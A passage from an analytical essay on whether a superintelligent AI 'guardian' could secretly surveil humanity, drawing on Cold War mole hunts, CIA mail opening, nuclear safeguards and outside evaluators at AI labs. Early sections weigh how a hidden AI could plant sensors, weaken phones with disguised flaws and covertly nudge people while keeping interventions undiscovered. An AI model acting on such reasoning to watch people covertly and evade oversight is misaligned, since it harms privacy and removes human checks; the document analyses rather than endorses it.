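| A rule about where people may take it off | Which places have other sensors | Enough overlapping sensors to leave no gaps |
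| An officer's request for an explanation or a better view | That somebody is watching | Longer observation, or a visit from someone posing as a meter reader |
| Warnings to stop | That ignoring them may lead to arrest | A distraction, a broken machine or a missing delivery |
| An inspector or police unit at the door | Who sent them, at least roughly | An anonymous tip to ordinary police, or a staged accident |

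The replacement for the tag would be the hardest to build. A phone in a pocket can record sound but hardly any video, and a careful plotter will leave it at home. The guardian could plant sensors in walls and lamp posts, but people might find them. If it planted one sensor for each of 8 billion people, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of being found and recognised, people would discover 8 a year on average.

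Software is easier to disguise. A guardian could weaken phones, as the CIA weakened cipher machines, with security flaws that look like ordinary programming mistakes. But engineers fix mistakes, as Frutiger and Caflisch did, so the guardian would have to notice each repair and find another way in.

A hidden guardian would also need more surveillance because it could not ask people questions. In the earlier panopticon example, 8 million innocent people are flagged each day. Suppose an officer would have to speak to one in ten of them to clear them. A hidden guardian would have to settle those 800,000 cases some other way. If it watched each person closely for another week, it would be closely watching about 5.6 million innocent people at any time. Even with far fewer false alarms, it would need extra surveillance to resolve any doubt that a simple question could settle.

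A hidden guardian also could not warn people. A visit from a police officer may be enough to stop someone who is only thinking about an attack, with no further action needed. A hidden guardian would have to intervene in that person's life without explaining why, possibly more than once.

### An AI with no staff

The best reply is that an AI, unlike the Manhattan Project, might need no staff who could leak. It would also have no voters or judges to satisfy, whereas Reagan had to justify his air strikes and prosecutors had to take ANOM's users to court. A guardian's risk of exposure is therefore probably lower than these human operations suggest.

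Caflisch did not know Crypto's secret when she began testing its machines, but as an engineer she noticed that something was wrong with them. The NSA had objected to hiring her because she was "too bright to remain unwitting". A guardian hidden in the world's phones would risk discovery by every engineer like her, and it could not control whom their employers hired without interfering much more.

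An AI could also intervene much earlier and more gently than police do. It might delay a parcel, arrange a job offer in another city, or prompt an old friend to get in touch with a lonely chemist. These events are common, so even someone who suspected interference could prove very little from a late parcel.

The earlier the guardian acts, the less it knows about who is dangerous. If only one in 100 people who start down a dangerous path would ever attempt an attack, then stopping 8,000 attackers at that stage means nudging 800,000 people. If the guardian instead intervenes late, and each disguise has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, it has a 92% chance of keeping all 8,000 interventions hidden. To have the same chance with 800,000 nudges, it would need a failure rate of 1 in 10 million. That may be realistic for a nudge as ordinary as a late parcel.

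The nudges would let a hidden guardian use less force, but they would not reduce the surveillance. To find people who had only begun to think about an attack, the guardian would have to monitor diaries and private conversations much more closely. It would then have to keep watching all 800,000 people to see whether the nudges had worked.

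## Mole hunts and the widening scope of secret security

A hidden guardian that watches people until it is sure they are harmless needs a way to become sure. Cold War intelligence services had the same problem when they hunted for moles, enemy spies in their own ranks, because an officer who had done nothing suspicious might be innocent or might be a very good spy. Some services responded by investigating more people, eventually including the people in charge. If secret security tends to widen like this, a guardian that runs for decades could end up watching far more people than it set out to. But the mole hunts may also have widened because of a few obsessive men.

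### Golitsyn's leads

In December 1961 Anatoly Golitsyn, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, defected in Finland. He told the CIA about a Soviet agent codenamed Sasha. James Angleton, who had run the CIA's counterintelligence staff since 1954, came to rely on Golitsyn almost completely.

Angleton's suspicion was reasonable at first. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009), a study published by the CIA, notes that Western services lost agents and operations and found real spies between 1959 and 1963. Angleton had also served in wartime London in a unit that knew about the Double Cross System. That system's success was one reason he later believed the Soviet Union was deceiving the West on a similar scale.

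According to an internal CIA history, Golitsyn brought several dozen leads to American citizens, some of them supposedly in the agency. The investigation of CIA staff, codenamed HONETOL, peaked in 1964 and 1965. The clues were thin. Sasha supposedly had a Slavic background and a surname beginning with K, and had served in Germany. Many innocent officers fitted at least part of that description. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym* notes that there were very few actual leads and many suspects. Angleton also let Golitsyn, who had supplied the description, read CIA personnel and operational files and help decide who matched it.

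Sources count the suspects differently. The Mary Ferrell Foundation says Angleton and his colleagues closely investigated 14 officers. In *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1993), the retired CIA officer Cleveland Cram cites the journalist David Wise's figure of more than 50 cases, but says that within the agency the hunt focused on only a handful of officers. The larger figure may include people investigators considered only briefly. The hunters showed the FBI four major cases, and it rejected all of them as not worth pursuing.

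The CIA's mole hunters never proved that any of the officers they suspected was a spy, but several lost their jobs or their prospects. In 1980 Congress allowed the CIA to compensate people whose careers had suffered unfairly from doubts about their loyalty, and some of the officers received payments.

Golitsyn eventually decided that Sasha was Igor Orlov, who had done contract work for the CIA in Germany. Cram thinks Golitsyn had confused two sources, the more valuable of whom was an American military officer. Another KGB defector, Yuri Nosenko, had given the CIA a lead to the same officer. Combining the two leads would probably have exposed the officer, but Angleton's staff didn't follow up Nosenko's lead because they thought Nosenko was a fake.

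### Nosenko, Bennett and Angleton himself

Nosenko had defected in 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said that the KGB had not used Kennedy's killer, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that he knew of no Soviet agent in the CIA. Golitsyn had also once said there was no such agent, but by then he claimed there was one. Nosenko's denial therefore made the CIA suspect him, since the KGB might have sent him to protect its mole. The CIA interrogated him harshly and imprisoned him for three years before its director, Richard Helms, had him released.

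It is unclear how responsible Angleton was for Nosenko's imprisonment. Robarge lists the claim that he ordered it among several that are not completely true or cannot be demonstrated. The CIA later accepted Nosenko as genuine, but Tennent Bagley, the officer who had handled him, still argued decades later that the KGB had sent Nosenko.

The suspicion spread to Canada. Clare Petty, who worked for Angleton, accused Leslie James Bennett, a civilian in the Canadian police's security service, and Angleton suggested that the Canadians consult Golitsyn. Bennett passed his polygraph tests and there was no substantial evidence against him, but the service dismissed him in 1972. The Canadian government eventually exonerated him.

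Petty then turned to his own boss, Angleton, and concluded that he was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent. The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole* lists other Americans whom CIA colleagues or KGB defectors had named as possible agents, including Henry Kissinger and William Colby, the CIA director who dismissed Angleton in 1974. Nobody has proved any of these allegations.

All this did not make the CIA secure. While Angleton was looking for a Soviet mole, a long-term Chinese agent and Karl Koecher, a translator who worked for Czech intelligence, both penetrated the agency. Robarge judges that Sasha did much less damage than Angleton feared, and less than the hunt for him did.

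### MI5 investigates its own chief

In Britain, the discovery that several Cambridge graduates had spied for Moscow led MI5 to look for more spies. Some of its officers came to suspect Sir Roger Hollis, its director general from 1956 to 1965, and his deputy, Graham Mitchell. MI5 says on its website that the investigation lasted from 1964 to 1971 and reached no firm conclusions.

The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, described the result more firmly in March 1981. She said the investigators had found nothing incriminating and had concluded that Hollis had not been a Russian agent, but had not conclusively proved his innocence, because "it is very often impossible to prove innocence" (Hansard, 1981).

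A few officers refused to accept the result, so in 1974 the government asked Lord Trend, a former Cabinet Secretary, to review it. In the text published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Thatcher says that Trend found the investigation exhaustive and objective, and that none of the leads identified Hollis as a spy. MI5 re-examined the affair in a strongly critical internal review in 1988.

Peter Wright, who had led the hunt within MI5, still accused Hollis in his 1987 memoir, *Spycatcher*. Two former KGB officers, Oleg Gordievsky and Oleg Kalugin, later said that Hollis had not worked for the KGB. But when the Institute of World Politics (2015) used the case to teach argument mapping, it posed the question of whether he had worked for Soviet military intelligence, a separate service. Cram reports that several senior KGB officers thought the public row about Hollis must be some obscure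 British intelligence operation.

### Letters and dissidents

The mole hunts seriously harmed a fairly small number of people, but two other secret CIA programmes reached many more. The table draws on AARC's *Volume 4*, an archive's introduction to Senate hearings on mail opening; the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from the Senate inquiry led by Frank Church; and the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry into the CIA. The number of names taken from the mail comes from committee text reproduced in Alpha History's *Church Committee domestic intelligence 1976*.

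| | Mail opening (HTLINGUAL) | Operation CHAOS |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1952 to 1973 | 1967 to 1974 |
| Original purpose | To learn about Soviet intelligence from mail to and from the Soviet Union | To find out whether American dissident groups had foreign contacts |
| What the CIA collected | Over 215,000 opened letters | About 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on US citizens |
| What it indexed | Nearly 1.5 million names | Over 300,000 people and organisations |

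The CIA could target anyone who wrote to the Soviet Union, whether or not it suspected them. The Washington Post (1975) reported that the agency had opened the mail of elected politicians, including Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey. By 1971 CIA staff were writing memos on how to handle officials' letters, according to the exhibit list in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*.

The mail programme's achievements are hard to assess. A 1973 report prepared for the CIA's director, quoted by the Rockefeller Commission, calls it a "basic counterintelligence asset" that gave insight into Soviet activities and interests. That is a much looser aim than catching spies, and the programme could hardly fail to meet it, since nearly any letter from Moscow offers some insight into Soviet interests.

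CHAOS widened partly because its agents collected Americans' names both on campus and abroad. Janos, writing for the History Channel's website, explains that agents joined the American New Left at universities to learn its language and habits before they went abroad to look for foreign connections. The CIA ultimately found no evidence of foreign influence on domestic dissent, according to *Operation CHAOS*, a short online history.

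People whose names were indexed weren't necessarily followed. Even if all 300,000 names had belonged to people, only about 2.4% would have been Americans with their own files. The rest might have appeared once, in a report about somebody else. The equivalent for a guardian would be to watch a very large group lightly and a small group closely, with people easily moving from the first to the second.

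### Four steps from suspicion to more suspicion

Secret security could widen without anyone planning it, in four steps.

1. Investigators look for a hidden enemy and find nothing. They take this as a sign of how well the enemy hides, and look further.
2. The people they wrongly suspect don't know about it or can't see the evidence, so they can't clear themselves.
3. An investigator could also be the enemy, particularly one who never finds anybody, so somebody has to watch the investigators.
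4. Nobody outside knows enough to tell them to stop.

Nosenko's case fits the pattern in which finding nothing leads to a wider search. Naming a mole would have supported Golitsyn, but Nosenko named none, so he seemed to be protecting one. Angleton did not trust confirmation much either. When a KGB officer offered information in 1966 that seemed to support Golitsyn's story of a mole, Angleton decided the officer was a provocateur.

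There is a sensible version of this reasoning, though. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a chance p that the agency has a mole, and that a search would find the mole with probability d. If the search never accuses anyone falsely, then after it finds nothing

P(mole | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the chance that a mole exists is initially put at 50%. If a search that would detect 80% of moles finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 17%. If the search would detect only 10%, the estimate falls to 47%, and even ten independent searches of that kind leave it at 26%. An investigator facing a very skilful enemy is therefore right to stay suspicious for a long time, but finding nothing should never raise the estimate. Angleton erred more by treating denials as support for his suspicions than by continuing to look.

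CHAOS fits this step less well. Even if it had reasoned calmly, the CIA would have had to check a great many people and their contacts to be confident that no dissident group had foreign backing. The mail programme barely fits, because the CIA could expand it simply by opening more letters.

The accused sometimes got a chance to answer, but it didn't always help. Bennett took polygraph tests and lost his job anyway, and interrogators treated Nosenko's answers as lies. Hollis died in 1973, eight years before the allegations became public. The physicist Wilfrid Mann did better after a 1979 book hinted that he was a Soviet spy and reporters soon identified him. The accusation hurt him, but because it was public, he knew what he had to answer. He denied the story, American officials vouched for him, and he wrote a rebuttal that Cram thought settled the matter.

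Investigators came under suspicion in both mole hunts. Petty's reasoning about Angleton is easy to follow, since a mole in charge of the hunt would make sure it failed, but an incompetent or unlucky hunter would get the same results. The second case came after the Cold War. Sulick, Webb and Kelton (2023), in *Former CIA Counterintelligence Chiefs Weigh in on The Fourth Man*, complain that a book by Robert Baer, another former CIA officer, falsely leads readers to conclude that Paul Redmond was a KGB spy. Redmond had helped to catch one of the worst spies in the agency's history. The mail programme and CHAOS show no such pattern, perhaps because their staff were mostly watching outsiders.

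The watchers could sometimes be stopped. The FBI turned down four of Angleton's cases, Helms released Nosenko, and the CIA ended the mail programme and CHAOS before newspapers exposed them. But the mail programme had lasted about 20 years by then, and the CIA's director of security told the Church Committee that he had known throughout his time in the job that it was illegal.

Knowing about abuses was not enough to start an inquiry either. According to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, the CIA's inspector general in May 1973 listed mail opening and CHAOS among the agency's potentially embarrassing activities. Outside inquiries began only after the *New York Times* reported on domestic spying in December 1974. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and passed a law requiring warrants for spying on Americans, as The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence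 Chief James Angleton* (2018) recounts.

Some outsiders also push for more surveillance. Presidents Johnson and Nixon repeatedly asked whether foreigners were behind the antiwar movement, which is partly why the CIA kept investigating it.

### Agencies that everyone knew about

All of these agencies were known to exist, so they are closer to an acknowledged guardian with secret methods than to a hidden one. The FBI, a publicly known agency, had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters and opened 65,000 of them in 1972, according to the committee text in Alpha History.

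East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, went much further. Every East German knew it existed, but its methods and the names of its informers were secret. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly twice as many as in 1970, and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers. In a country of about 16.4 million, about one person in 60 worked for it as staff or an informer, and they watched many more people.

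The Stasi is strong evidence that surveillance can widen even when people know who is watching. People could guess that a colleague was an informer, but they could not check, and they had no independent court or newspaper to complain to. The ruling party could have told the Stasi to shrink, but it wanted more surveillance. An openly acknowledged AI guardian that nobody could correct might expand its surveillance in the same way.

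Unlike a hidden guardian, the Stasi could leave people alone even if they knew it existed, as long as they caused no trouble.

### The cost of too little suspicion

Aldrich Ames, whom Redmond helped catch, was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985. He betrayed many of the agency's best Soviet sources, and the Soviets executed at least ten of them. The CIA knew it was losing agents but did not catch him until 1994, even though he had paid more than half a million dollars in cash for a house. He passed two polygraph tests during that time.

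Officers who remembered Angleton had good reasons not to want another mole hunt. Robarge writes that an "anti-Angleton orthodoxy" took hold at the agency soon after he left. This attitude may have slowed the search for Ames, though ordinary carelessness would also explain much of the delay. After wrongly accusing loyal officers, an agency can become too slow to suspect a real mole, so a wide hunt may leave the agency less secure even after the hunt ends.

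Better evidence would have helped more than a wider search. Ames's spending was a clue about one man, unlike Golitsyn's description, which fitted many. The CIA used only one of its two leads to Sasha. The British followed a lead from Golitsyn, then used further information from Nosenko, whom they had no reason to distrust, and found a real spy, the Admiralty clerk John Vassall.

### What would carry over to a guardian

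Much of the CIA's trouble came from human ambition and pride. Cram thinks Golitsyn changed his story about a mole to stay important to Angleton, and Angleton held on to his theories long after others had discredited them. An AI need not care about its reputation or career. It might also draw the right conclusion when a search finds nothing, and so avoid treating a denial as proof of guilt.

An AI guardian would also have fewer colleagues to suspect, since a single system with no staff has no officers like Petty or Hollis. If it ran as many copies, however, it might have to check whether a rival AI had corrupted any of them. A corrupted copy could report that everything was fine, just as a human mole would. The guardian could compare its copies much more thoroughly than the CIA could compare its officers, but it would be surveilling machines rather than people.

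A hidden guardian would still have difficulty clearing innocent people, and because it cannot question them, it might never clear some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it comes to suspect 1,000 innocent people a year. If clearing each person took a year of silent watching, 1,000 people would be under suspicion at once. If it could never clear anyone, the total after 50 years would be 50,000, minus any who had died.

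An acknowledged guardian could also give people a way to challenge what it believed about them, though a careful plotter would lie.

A guardian's mistakes would also last longer if nobody outside could point them out. Golitsyn's confusion of two sources lasted throughout the hunt, although the CIA already had the information that would have cleared it up. A superintelligent AI would probably have noticed that mistake. It would find it harder to notice that it had overestimated a danger, because it would expect a year without a catastrophe whether its surveillance was working or there had been nothing to prevent. Outside scientists could test an acknowledged guardian's estimate of the danger if it published the evidence. A hidden guardian would have to test its estimate itself, perhaps by watching some people less and seeing what happened, and it might reasonably think that too dangerous.

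## What declared inspections save and what they miss

An acknowledged guardian could openly ask people what they are working on and then visit them to check, which neither a mole hunter nor a hidden guardian can do. This is called declared inspection, because the guardian checks sites, materials or activities that the inspected party has itself reported, under known rules. If it worked well enough, the guardian could leave almost everybody else alone. However, declared inspection can miss undeclared activity, which is relevant work that the inspected party has not reported.

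Nuclear safeguards are the best-developed example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, uses them to check that countries aren't turning nuclear material into weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the checks cover only selected facilities in the five countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Nearly all other countries have agreed to declare everything.

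### How nuclear safeguards work

1. The country declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, preferably before building it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts. The stock at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, gives the amount that should be there. Staff measure what is there, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for".
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.
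4. They visit, compare the plant's books with the country's reports, count items and measure a sample of them.
5. The IAEA reports its conclusions every year.

The checks are meant to catch the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, and to catch it in time. The IAEA publishes estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

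| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these figures. In practice, the agency has usually aimed for about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A government with the metal ready could finish the weapon parts before the inspectors came back.

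Measurements are also imprecise. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the quick methods that leave an item intact have errors of 1 to 10%, and laboratory analysis usually has errors of 0.1 to 1%. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 0.1% error that was always in the same direction would hide 8 kg, enough for a bomb.

Safeguards mostly monitor material. Cameras point at storage ponds and casks, and nobody monitors what technicians do after work. As an invented example, suppose 100 sites employ 200 people each. Watching all 20,000 people through every working day would take about 37 million hours of observation a year. If inspectors instead spent five days at each of 45 sites and watched everybody there, the total would be 360,000 hours, about 1% as much.

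### Inspecting 45 sites out of 100

Those 45 visits can catch a good deal if the inspectors choose the sites at random. Suppose there are N declared sites, d of them are cheating, and the inspectors visit n. If they recognise cheating whenever they see it, the chance that they find at least one cheat is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 100 sites, 5 cheats and 45 visits, this is

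1 − (55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 95%

If 10 sites were cheating, 25 visits would be enough for the same chance. If only one were, the inspectors would need 95.

The IAEA uses similar reasoning inside a plant. It designs its samples to give a specified probability of detecting falsified records (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*). To take 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 200 cans holding 2 kg each, a thief has to empty four cans. Inspectors who test about 105 cans have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those four. The agency calculates sample sizes with an approximate formula, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact size is never more than three items smaller.

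A careful thief would instead take 40 grams from every can, which is only 2% of each and which a quick measurement might miss. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines a remedy, which is to test each can separately and also combine the small differences between the reported and measured amounts.

No sampling plan can catch cheating at a site that isn't on the list. Suppose there are still five cheating sites and 45 visits, but some of the five sites are undeclared.

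| Cheating sites on the list | Cheating sites off the list | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 3 | 70% |
| 1 | 4 | 45% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the inspectors could visit all 100 declared sites and still find nothing.

Even the top row is less reassuring for a guardian than for the IAEA. If all five sites belong to one government, finding one exposes that government and justifies searching everywhere else. But if they belong to five unconnected groups, each making a plague, the guardian has to find all five, and a random sample of 45 has only about a 1.6% chance of including them all.

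### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had declared the reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared material in place. They did not inspect other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets. Iraq was also building a much larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which it had not declared.

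After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it let inspectors go anywhere. That June, a team acting on American intelligence photographed lorries near Fallujah driving away with the enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Iraq also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel between inspections. The war interrupted the work. Inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

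The IAEA traces its later reforms to the discovery of undeclared material and activities in several countries. It had mostly checked whether declarations were correct, but from 1993 it also looked for ways to check whether they were complete. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary extra agreement. Countries that accept it must also report on their uranium mines, research into making and processing nuclear fuel, and exports of specialised equipment and materials such as very pure graphite. Inspectors can visit many more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

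If this wider search leads the IAEA to conclude that a country has no undeclared activities, the agency can do fewer routine inspections at some declared plants. An acknowledged guardian might also be able to check some declared sites less often, but it would first have to search well beyond the places people had told it about.

### Chemical plants and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has an inspectorate. Its members declare their weapons and many of their chemical plants, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none ever has.

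Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up under international supervision. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN inquiry held the Syrian government responsible. The inspectors could confirm that Syria had given up what it declared, but not that it had declared everything.

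The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991, but their hosts had prepared cover stories, and the experts left suspicious but without a confession. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

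Inspectors would probably have made the programme harder to hide, but the IAEA's methods are poorly suited to germs. Making plutonium requires a reactor, and a recorded stock of 8 kg does not grow. Bacteria that divide every half hour can multiply a millionfold in ten hours, so one missing vial matters as much as a full tank, and the accounts show very little. A vaccine factory also uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory.

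An acknowledged guardian that only had to prevent nuclear attacks could therefore rely heavily on inspecting large plants. To prevent engineered plagues, it would have to know what was happening in many small laboratories, and perhaps in kitchens.

### Iran and the end of New START

Inspectors also need permission to enter. In Iran they have mostly lacked it since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to the other facilities. The agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

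Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that level, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. According to the IAEA's table, making bomb parts from uranium in that form takes one to three weeks. By mid-November 2026, the agency had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Libnanews rightly adds that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

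Iran and the agency did try to restart inspections. They signed an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared it void that November, according to the text of the November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran says inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends.

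The bombed sites included some that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited. Other governments may conclude that a declaration gives an enemy a list of targets. An acknowledged guardian would face the same suspicion if it inspected sites and destroyed the ones it judged dangerous, so people might declare less.

The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's nuclear arsenals. Their last arms treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and ended in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end to 2023, when Russia formally refused inspections and stopped the required data exchanges. Both governments said they still respected the limits, but neither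 could send inspectors to check.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The declaration, as published in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), does not mention inspection.

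A superintelligent guardian might be able to force its way in, as the victors did in Iraq. It would learn more from an inspection that nobody can refuse than from an invited one, but forcing one would also provoke more resistance.

### Satellites and informers

Open inspection has never been the only way to verify arms control. Starting with their first arms treaties in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the spy satellites each used to check the other's compliance. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. New START's inspectors could check that on site, and researchers have since worked on ways to authenticate a warhead without learning its design.

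Outsiders also exposed Iran's main enrichment plants. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders announced in 2009 that their intelligence services had been watching another plant, under a mountain near Qom. Inspectors then went to both sites, which they could examine far more thoroughly than a satellite could, but they had relied on others to locate them.

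Declarations make this search easier. Suppose satellite images show 1,000 buildings that might be enrichment plants, and 950 of them match sites on a declared list. Investigators can then focus on the other 50. A hidden guardian could read the IAEA's files and use the same list. But it could not demand a new list for a new danger, such as laboratories able to build viruses, so it would have to investigate every possible site itself.

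An acknowledged guardian could also ask for help by publishing a telephone number, offering a reward and protecting anyone who came forward, as Scher proposes for AI treaties. Pasechnik and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law both knew whom to approach. A worried technician cannot report her employer to a guardian she has never heard of, so a hidden guardian would have to watch her to find out what she knew.

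Intelligence work can be much more intrusive than inspection. Photographing a roof from space barely affects anyone's privacy, but reading an engineer's email or recruiting his colleagues as informants clearly invades it. The more an acknowledged guardian had to rely on such intrusive methods, the less inspection would reduce its need for surveillance.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

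If the danger is a rival AI, the sites to inspect are AI laboratories. Companies have let outsiders test their models for several years, mostly on the companies' own terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about the company's models, which makes them similar to an IAEA audit.

The non-profit METR has done much of this work. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, METR (2025) had access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic risk report, part of which it judged did not adequately support its own conclusion. But when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published.

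In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Illinois has passed a law on AI audits, but a state law has little power over a laboratory in another country.

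Anthropic has gone furthest since then. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs permission to publish.

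OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes them in his post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
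| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | One run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. Mowshowitz also notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff.

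The evaluators' independence is another concern. The companies choose them, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, whose AI business will evaluate Anthropic, already had a commercial partnership with it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to their models. Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

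### What the evaluators could tell a guardian

A guardian watching for rival builders could learn a lot from evaluators like METR's, but only about the companies that give those evaluators access.

| What the guardian wants to know | What evaluators could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is a company's newest model deceiving its makers? | Training records, test results and monitoring logs | Runs outside the agreed scope |
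| Is the company close to building a superintelligence? | The abilities of unreleased models | Details of design, which Anthropic withholds |
| Is it breaking its safety promises? | A good deal at Anthropic | Most of it at OpenAI |
| Is anybody else building one? | Nothing | Every laboratory without evaluators, and every secret one |

The bottom row shows the same problem as in Iraq, and the laboratories outside the arrangement may be among the less careful ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of these, only xAI signed the White House accord. To find builders who declare nothing, a guardian would need other evidence, such as where the advanced chips have gone.

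Six people also cannot read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell compares them with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic had used the same comparison. Krell says banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice, while the six researchers will see only a small part of one company's work. The sampling formula supports his point: if 5 of 1,000 internal experiments had gone badly wrong and the evaluators could study 60 at random, they would have only about a 27% chance of finding even one of the 5.

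A superintelligent guardian with access to every record in the laboratory could read them all instead of sampling, which would raise the 27% to nearly 100% for anything that left a trace. This would be much more intrusive than checking the cans in a uranium store, because much of the evidence at an AI company is in what employees write to each other. An inspector looking for a concealed project would want to read those messages, including the personal ones.

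## Watching computer chips or watching people

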